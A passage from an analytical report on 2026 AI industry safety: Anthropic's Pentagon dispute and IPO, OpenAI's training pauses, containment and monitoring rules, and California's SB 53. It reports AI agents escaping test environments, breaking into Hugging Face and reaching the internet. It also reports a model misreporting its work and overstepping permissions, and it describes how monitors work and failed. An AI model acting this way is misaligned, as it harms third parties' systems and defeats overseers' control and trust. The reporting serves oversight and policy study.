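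The billions in lost business were a forecast, and the court suspended the broadest measures after four weeks. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report based on Reuters and Al Jazeera, describes the billions as business that Anthropic says it has already lost, but the documented losses are much smaller.

| Item | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|
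| A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration | Reported loss |
| The Pentagon excluded Claude from its systems, putting at risk an agreement worth up to $200 million | Reported exclusion, final loss unclear |
| More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with fears and doubts | Reported event, no stated loss |
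| Defence-related revenue would fall by 50–100%, and 2026 revenue by billions | Forecast if all the measures took effect |
| Anthropic "may experience material revenue losses" | Warning to investors |
| Government hostility may affect commercial customers and partners | Warning to investors |

Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon ended its agreement with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government argued in the California case that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated.

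The warnings in the prospectus need careful reading, because shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a risk, while including an unnecessary one does it little harm. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who says long lists are common. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, also warned investors that worse relations with the government could hurt its business.

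Some parts of Anthropic's list of risk factors are less routine. The list fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Reuters thought Anthropic's warning about the government went further than SpaceX's because it covered customers and partners with no connection to the government. The 100 worried customers suggest this danger is real. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing also lists Amodei's reputation as a risk.

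In June, according to the prospectus, the Commerce Department also restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. The department later lifted the restrictions. There is no evidence that they were a punishment for Anthropic's two limits on military use, so they do not count toward the cost of those limits, but they show how much damage a government can do to an AI company without being an important customer.

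According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, Anthropic also warned investors that it cannot guarantee the rest of the industry will adopt similar safety measures, and that a serious accident with any company's model could bring a public backlash and strict regulation for every AI company. This is the harm to rivals in the two-company example, and Anthropic would suffer it no matter how careful it was.

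Anthropic also warned that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophe caused by its models. Insurers could give AI companies more reason to prevent such catastrophes by charging careless companies higher premiums, but only if they were willing to cover that risk.

### Whether safety helped Anthropic sell

Anthropic grew quickly during the dispute. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue extended over a full year) rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed a confidential draft of its prospectus, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Combined with the first-half total, this implies that revenue more than doubled from about $4.7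 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, the first full quarter after the designation.

Both courts heard arguments about this success. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic's reputation much, since investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion afterwards. Lin answered a similar argument by saying that Anthropic had done well because her court had suspended the measures. Her answer is fair for Trump's order and the ban on commercial dealings, but no court had suspended the designation at issue in Washington. Anthropic's revenue grew while the Pentagon and its contractors were under orders to remove Claude from their work, so exclusion from that market alone did little visible damage to the company as a whole.

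Anthropic's sales do not show whether the refusal attracted customers. The company applied the same two restrictions throughout the year, yet it grew far more slowly in the third quarter than in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of some recent models, a strong new model from OpenAI, a problem with how long Anthropic kept customers' data from one of its models, and possibly the season. If he is right, most customers were choosing on quality. A company that makes the best product for writing code can sell well even if it holds an unpopular principle.

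Business customers' behavior during the dispute suggests the same thing. The companies that contacted Anthropic did so out of "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. Some may have admired its refusal, but their urgent worry was about the government. A business association and a group of investors who choose companies partly for their values joined a brief supporting Anthropic, but they didn't have to buy anything to do so.

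The share offering is also ambiguous. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the most any company has raised by going public. According to Freedom Bunker, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Before the market opened the next morning, the day Michael gave his interview, they were trading at around $87.63, still above the offer price. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, complained about the interview's timing, but the price had already fallen well below its first-day peak of $115.10.

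These investors could have read that the government was hostile to the company and that its products might endanger humanity, but they evidently still expected large profits. Their willingness to buy shows that they did not think the dispute had made Anthropic a bad investment, but not that they thought its safety standards made it a good one. Anthropic's founders presented it to them as "a deeply values-driven organization". Yet Mowshowitz thought that the prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, including by slowing down alone. If he read it correctly, Anthropic itself did not expect such sacrifices to appeal to shareholders.

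Anthropic's prospectus shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, but the loss has nothing to do with the Pentagon. Anthropic had borrowed money that it could repay in shares, and most of the loss came from an accounting rule that counted the debt as growing when the shares became more valuable. Mowshowitz calculates that the business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

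### A customer that is also the government

Only one customer is on record as objecting to the two restrictions themselves. The partner that switched models and the companies that called in alarm were reacting to what the government might do to them. If the market had penalised Anthropic for the restrictions, many customers would have left for rivals with looser rules.

Some of the Pentagon's measures resemble what a large private buyer could do. A carmaker can drop a brake supplier and forbid its other suppliers to use those brakes in parts they make for its cars. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld works roughly this way. But a carmaker cannot order other companies to stop buying the brakes, or forbid its suppliers to use them in their own delivery vans. Trump's order and Hegseth's ban did the equivalent. Lin relied on this distinction when she held that the government had used its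 power as a sovereign rather than as a party to a contract.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon by arguing that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential product. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do, but it gives the Treasury no reason to stop using Claude.

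So most of the threatened cost came from the state, not the market. In terms of the two-company example, the sales Anthropic lost directly by keeping its standard were tiny, and the possible punishment was at least twenty times as large.

Competition still mattered, because it made it easier for the government to punish Anthropic. Hegseth told Amodei that he had other suppliers, and OpenAI's deal on the day of the deadline showed that he did. If every leading company had insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon could have accepted them, gone without the best models or tried to compel a company under the Defense Production Act. OpenAI and xAI instead agreed to "any lawful" use, which made Anthropic's refusal more damaging to Anthropic and less of a problem for the Pentagon.

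Anthropic also had advantages that few other companies have. It earned almost nothing from government agencies, and its models were good enough that parts of the government kept using them. A company that earned half its revenue from defence work could hardly have taken the same risk. Anthropic knew about the threat when it refused, so its refusal is strong evidence that it meant what it had said about these two uses. The refusal is much weaker evidence that other companies could do the same.

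The punishment probably affected those other companies more than Anthropic. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Henderson warned in her dissent that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk becoming a "national security threat". OpenAI announced its deal hours after the government began to punish Anthropic. Google signed almost two months after the designation, when every company that dealt with the Pentagon knew it could be punished for refusing.

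## OpenAI's stricter rules after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Over the next four months, while competing closely with Anthropic, OpenAI twice paused some of its most advanced training, withheld a model it had planned to release, and adopted rules stricter than those in its 2025 Preparedness Framework.

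### From the break-in to the release of Astra

OpenAI ran the agents without the usual safety restrictions because it expected an isolated test environment to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI was not monitoring them either. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

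OpenAI immediately stopped any research in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model tasks and rewards good results. A model trained this way may learn to earn the reward in ways the developer didn't want, such as breaking into another computer to look for the answer.

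OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that a coming model called Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue.

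Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause and announced that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework because it needed an approach that went further.

The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the July break-in, using tasks so hard that an agent might attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra that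 month, but at first planned to limit its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

### A second escape and a withheld model

On 20 September, an agent in a training run that OpenAI had meant to keep offline got round the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case for its training had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences again. It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

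Monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Under a rule OpenAI had set in August, staff should pause any activity that likely violates a critical security boundary unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule covered this alert, OpenAI missed the deadline by about two hours.

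The pause ended on 1 October. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* gives its length as 11 days, counting from the escape. But OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after stopping the affected run, and announced it on 25 September, so most of its advanced training may have stopped for as little as six days.

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from those in the pause. It wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complicated jobs on its own, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. But it was less honest about what it had done, and more inclined to carry on without permission or to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off and that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves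 next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. The decision is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI made a sacrifice for safety. Customers do not want an agent that misreports its own work, so the company also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. It also hoped to build later models on the same base, so that much of what it had spent would not be wasted.

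### What the new rules require

OpenAI set out its new rules most fully on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The post divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. In research, OpenAI cannot yet be confident of how a model will behave, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Once employees use the model for practical work, they can connect it to the wider internet, company messages and code, and its own good behaviour matters more.

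Except for Critical models, the review before a model moves from research to staff use is new. But OpenAI does not specify what a model must achieve to pass. It says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the board.

**Safety cases.** A safety case explains why an activity is safe enough, with evidence for each step, so that readers can see which assumptions the conclusion depends on. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes such documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It should cover the model's alignment, the tasks and grading used in training, containment, monitoring, and the handling of past incidents. Staff should also record their dissent by describing in advance how the run could go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety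 and the chief scientist would all have to approve.

Mowshowitz praised the list but wanted the board and technical staff to have a veto as well, since all three approvers are senior managers. He also doubted that following every item would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The September safety case was wrong about containment, but it stated its assumptions, so OpenAI could see at once that the argument for continuing had failed.

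**Training without live internet access.** On 23 October OpenAI announced that it would train frontier models on a stored copy of the web, so they can practise browsing and using applications without touching real sites. The company will restore access once better safeguards justify it, but has not described those safeguards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. According to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI also uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out, and has made these tests part of its safety cases.

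OpenAI's monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model reads and writes. If a detector finds something worrying, it passes the case to automated investigators, which check the agent's actions and written reasoning for data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. A model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't, so before release OpenAI now evaluates how easy a model is to monitor.

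OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored. Inference is the computing a model uses to produce text and actions. If a training run uses 1,000 units for inference and another 500 to update the model's weights, monitoring adds 200 units, which raises the total from 1,500 to 1,700, or about 13%. Constantin overstated this as "a fifth of the machine", but the increase is still large for a company short of computing power. The percentage also varies a lot between kinds of work.

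**Stopping a run.** In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can halt a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. Stopping a run no longer depends on each research project's own way of shutting down. The system cannot resolve confusion about whether to stop, which caused a large part of the delay in September.

The table compares these measures with the 2025 framework. The last column is a judgement about how much of each measure is new.

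| Measure in 2026 | Nearest rule in April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pause Astra work that lacks strong enough security | A Critical model needs safeguards during development | Applies the old rule, slightly before OpenAI was sure it applied |
| Release Astra once safeguards are judged sufficient | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Applies the old rule |
| Monitor all tool-using reinforcement learning and tests for models at Sol's level or above | Safeguards during development for Critical models | Goes further, because Sol was rated only High |
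| Train every frontier model without live internet access | No general ban | Goes further |
| Document safety before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues | A Safeguards Report on models that reach a threshold | Goes further, but still partly a goal |
| Review a model before staff use it | Safeguards required before release, or earlier if Critical | Goes further |
| Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra for dishonesty and overstepping its permissions | Thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Probably goes further |

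The last row is uncertain because the 2025 rules could also have justified the decision. When OpenAI assessed Astra, it treated unauthorised actions by the model as one of two ways that a Critical cybersecurity ability could cause harm. If GPT-6.1 Astra was equally capable, a tendency to overstep its permissions would have counted against it under the old framework. But Jain attributed the decision to OpenAI's general bar for alignment and did not mention a threshold.

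OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December, so the April 2025 version, including its clause on careless rivals, remains the latest. At the end of September the company was still working on a framework to codify its safety-case guidelines. It has explained the new rules in posts, some of which describe settled practice while others describe what "should" happen. Until OpenAI collects the rules in one document, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a later departure from them is a breach, an exception or a change of policy.

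### Why OpenAI tightened its rules

The Critical threshold had some effect of its own. OpenAI set it in December 2023, when doing so required almost no sacrifice from the company. In August 2026, it announced that the threshold might have been crossed, a day after reaching that conclusion, and delayed part of the work on its next major product. This is how an if-then commitment should work. But the threshold did not determine how long the delay lasted. OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient, and it did so 25 days after its first announcement.

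The break-in explains more of the new rules. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, was not involved, so the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running on models for which the framework did not require safeguards during development against severe harm. The new rules address that gap by extending monitoring to models at Sol's level and banning live internet access regardless of a model's rating.

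The break-in also raised *h*, the part of the harm from carelessness that comes back to the company in the two-company example. When an agent breaks into another business, there is an identifiable victim, public investigations follow, and courts have a specific act to judge. The American chemical industry's programme likewise seems to have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce routine emissions.

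Legal exposure probably added to the pressure, but Florida's request for an emergency order and California's lawsuit came too late to have caused the August measures. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June, before the break-in, but asked for the order, which would have halted ChatGPT's development, only after the September pause. California sued on 16 November, when most of the stricter rules were already in place. OpenAI could still expect more lawsuits after July, and it would have had trouble calling a second break-in unforeseeable if it had carried on as before.

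Political pressure peaked in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Lawmakers were calling for slower development, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. But President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI was not acting under a federal order to stop.

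Competition led OpenAI to strengthen some of its promises. After Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to sign, because the company linked the agreements to commitments it had made to the White House. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz thought that nobody was forcing the company, but that it had fallen short of Altman's pledge.

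The details support the second part of his view. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, though Apollo may report a refusal to confirm. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. So far, Anthropic's pledge has increased what OpenAI promises more than what it delivers.

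Rivals' own restrictions may also have made the internet ban easier to adopt. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its ban. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, had questioned whether cutting data centres off from the internet would improve safety enough to justify the burden on a company acting alone. He had in mind a stricter separation, in which researchers would have to move to the data centres. By October OpenAI was no longer acting alone, and its stored copy of the web let it avoid most of that burden.

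### What the stricter rules cost

On 30 November OpenAI wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". In August it had written of "great cost and delays" to its research. It gave no figure either time. OpenAI made the November statement while arguing for standards that would bind its rivals, so it had a reason to emphasise the competitive disadvantage.

The two pauses together lasted about 25 days, if the second is counted from 20 September. That is more than a quarter of the 92 days from July to September, but it is an upper limit on the time lost, because the August pause covered only reinforcement learning on models meant for release and researchers could do other work during both pauses. Some workloads, however, stayed paused after the main runs resumed because OpenAI still had to move them to more secure systems.

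OpenAI's release dates give little sign that it fell behind its competitors. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September, GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the same week that it announced its pause, and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) described the company as releasing models "at breakneck speed". The release dates cannot settle the question, because OpenAI had done much of the training for that autumn's models before the pause, and a delay in September might not affect releases for months. The clearest loss is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose October release OpenAI cancelled because of the model's behaviour.

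Mowshowitz thought the cancellation left Anthropic with "a clear edge" among the most capable models. He was judging model quality, though, and there is no comparable evidence that OpenAI lost customers or revenue. Third-quarter sales are weak evidence against such a loss, since Mowshowitz counted a strong new OpenAI model among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth.

How much ground a company loses by delaying also depends on what its rivals do. Anthropic put off the early training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it said had nothing to do with any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If the delays overlapped, OpenAI lost less than 25 days to its closest rival. OpenAI complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. A company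 in that position has to decide based on how much ground it fears losing, which may be more than it actually loses.

The permanent rules could be a greater burden than the pauses. OpenAI has to pay for monitoring on every run it covers, and it acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. Customers share the burden. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and defending computer systems, and would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

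### Short pauses that OpenAI could hardly avoid

The dates support a sceptical view of these pauses. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing that it was on hold. Four days later it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient, and less than three weeks after that another agent escaped. Each pause followed an incident after which carrying on would have embarrassed any company, and none kept a finished model off the market for as long as a season. In Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026), Von Arx asked whether OpenAI would patch the problem and resume as fast as possible, or find the root cause.

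Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had a more basic complaint, that OpenAI assumed its training must go ahead, with as few incidents as it could manage. He argued that a company should train models only if it can guarantee that they will not interfere with other people's systems, and that the difficulty of guaranteeing this is the company's own problem. Even the rules of 18 November do not meet that standard, since OpenAI accepts that any single layer of protection can fail and relies on the others to limit the harm.

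OpenAI answered that it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. During the September pause, it did more than close the gap that the agent had used. It also had its own models attack the remaining services with limited internet access, and they found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard. That shows how much the repairs after July had missed, which supports the sceptics' view of the first pause. But the second pause led to more than a superficial fix, because OpenAI looked for the weaknesses itself, patched its software, tightened its network restrictions and published the findings in October.

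The charge that events forced OpenAI to act is true of the first pause, since the company could hardly have kept running the same kind of test on the same systems. It is less true of the later rules. No regulator required OpenAI to monitor models below the Critical threshold or to give up live internet access for all frontier training, and the company kept both rules after training resumed.

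## Laws that make companies publish and follow their own standards

Before 2026, an AI company that broke its own safety framework risked mainly criticism. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, leaves companies to write their own frameworks but lets the state fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own. Legislators wrote in the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough.

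### What SB 53 requires

The main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, security for unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company.

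The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It therefore covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. An incident counts only if the model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The law sets no minimum level of safety, so a company could choose high thresholds and weak safeguards and still comply, as long as it described them and kept to them.

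A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results on or before the day it releases a new frontier model. This rule would have given critics a much better case against Google over its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law exempts giving a model to outsiders "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it, but a company would struggle to apply that exemption to an "experimental" release open to the public. The law also defines a frontier model by a fixed amount of computing, which makes it harder to argue, as OpenAI did, that GPT-4.1 needed no safety report because it was not a frontier model.

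Companies may still revise their frameworks at any time. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and "a justification for that modification". The law does not require advance notice or set any standard for the justification. A company could apparently loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 10 March, and publish the change on 31 March. Anthropic's first RSP was stricter because it required the company to publish a change before acting on it.

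Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. A company of that size that expected to lose even one day's sales by waiting for a safeguard could therefore save money by paying the fine, unless the state proved dozens of violations. A court's finding that the company had broken its word might hurt it more than the fine, by damaging its reputation and leading to later lawsuits.

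The law also makes it more likely that someone will report a breach. Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks can report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate against them. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has skipped a test, so these employees may be a better check on the company than anything it publishes.

### Rivals' models, New York and Europe

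SB 53 makes no exception for companies with careless rivals, and it limits the marginal-risk argument. Information from a model does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can already get it in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models are broadly trained, general-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini. Under the law, a chatbot adds no risk by repeating a textbook's explanation of a step in making a toxin, but the risk counts in full if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. Meta made a similar distinction in its 2026 framework.

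This prevents companies from using one another's releases to shorten the list of risks their frameworks must cover. It does not stop a company from writing a clause like OpenAI's about careless rivals.

New York (through its RAISE Act) and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The think tank considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

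Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both the Californian and European rules, shows some of what signing involves. Under the code, OpenAI publishes only a summary of its framework and must decide every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. California requires OpenAI to publish the framework itself, with limited redactions.

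The code does not require OpenAI to update a report if the model is "considered similarly safe or safer" under an appendix. The wording suggests a comparison with a model that already counts as safe. If so, a careless rival's release would not help a company under the code, though it could under OpenAI's own clause.

### The first alleged breach

In early February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by leaving out safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for such a model. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

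OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the safety report it published with the model.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, so it had a weak basis for ruling that ability out.

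Even if OpenAI's reading was right, OpenAI explained the rule only when it released a model that the rule might have held back. SB 53 requires a company to justify changes to its framework, but not interpretations of it. A company with vague rules can therefore get much of the benefit of a revision without having to announce one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

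The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. It sued OpenAI that November, but the case was mainly about other events.

### Separate documents for the law

In February OpenAI defended itself by interpreting the Preparedness Framework, and Nolan does not report that the company denied the framework was legally binding. On 28 May OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it named as its framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework remains a voluntary standard and includes practices that OpenAI described as going "beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic similarly has a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and the RSP as its voluntary policy.

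OpenAI's voluntary and legal documents both include its rule on releasing dangerous models. The voluntary document requires a model that reaches the High threshold to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under the legal document, a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels "is not deployed" unless OpenAI adds safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk".

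The two versions share a phrase, but the voluntary rule uses a model's abilities to determine whether it needs the safeguards, while the legal rule has OpenAI first decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI considers the model's abilities in that decision, and the document's middle tier for biology matches the High threshold, but the document does not attach particular safeguards to any tier. OpenAI might make the same decision under either rule, but a prosecutor would find it harder to prove a breach of the legal rule because that rule depends more on OpenAI's own judgement.

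| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Release | A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A model with unacceptable remaining risk needs more safeguards first |
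| Development | Work on a Critical model stops until OpenAI has specified safeguards | OpenAI may approve further work if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Manipulating people | Not tracked | Covered, but without thresholds |
| Careless rivals | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on four conditions | No such clause |

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but a year later the law required it to address manipulation again. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, so the requirement probably came from the European code. But OpenAI calls its work on manipulation "exploratory" and still relies mainly on monitoring after release.

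The rule that led OpenAI to pause some work on Astra in August is clearer in the voluntary document. The legal document only implies a similar rule, by letting OpenAI approve further development when the remaining risk is acceptable. The legal document also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally.

OpenAI may not have separated the two documents completely. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, which also describes the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI writes that the documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the legal one refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company approves releases. The attorney general could argue that both are binding, and OpenAI could answer that it has named the one it intends to be judged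 by.

### Whether companies promise less

Laws like SB 53 could give outsiders more reason to trust a company's safety rules, because they make it riskier for the company to break those rules or change them unnoticed. But they also make specific promises riskier. The state can fine a company that promises to stop training until its weights are secure and then keeps training, though it can do little if the company promised only to take appropriate measures.

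There is some evidence of the first effect. The Future of Life Institute found that several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. OpenAI now promises to publish a changelog, with its reasons, within 30 days of any material update to its legal framework. SB 53 would also require a company to justify a change like Anthropic's unadvertised 2024 exception for careless rivals, if the change was material. But Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing and explaining new versions before any law required it, so the law probably has more effect on companies that were less open.

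The evidence that companies promise less in response to these laws is circumstantial. OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to the legal framework, which contains cautious wording such as "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect, but Holden Karnofsky had begun pushing for that change seven months before the state enacted the law.

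OpenAI adopted stricter rules on monitoring and internet access after July 2026, when it was already subject to SB 53. This is evidence that such laws don't simply make companies weaken their standards. But OpenAI published the rules in posts on its website rather than in its framework, so breaking one might not count as breaking the framework. OpenAI could still be fined for lying about the rules, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.

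In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the state to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A company that cared only about limiting its legal risk would be unlikely to ask for this. But OpenAI had just taken on some burden by tightening its own rules, and a stricter law would put a similar burden on its rivals.

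### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

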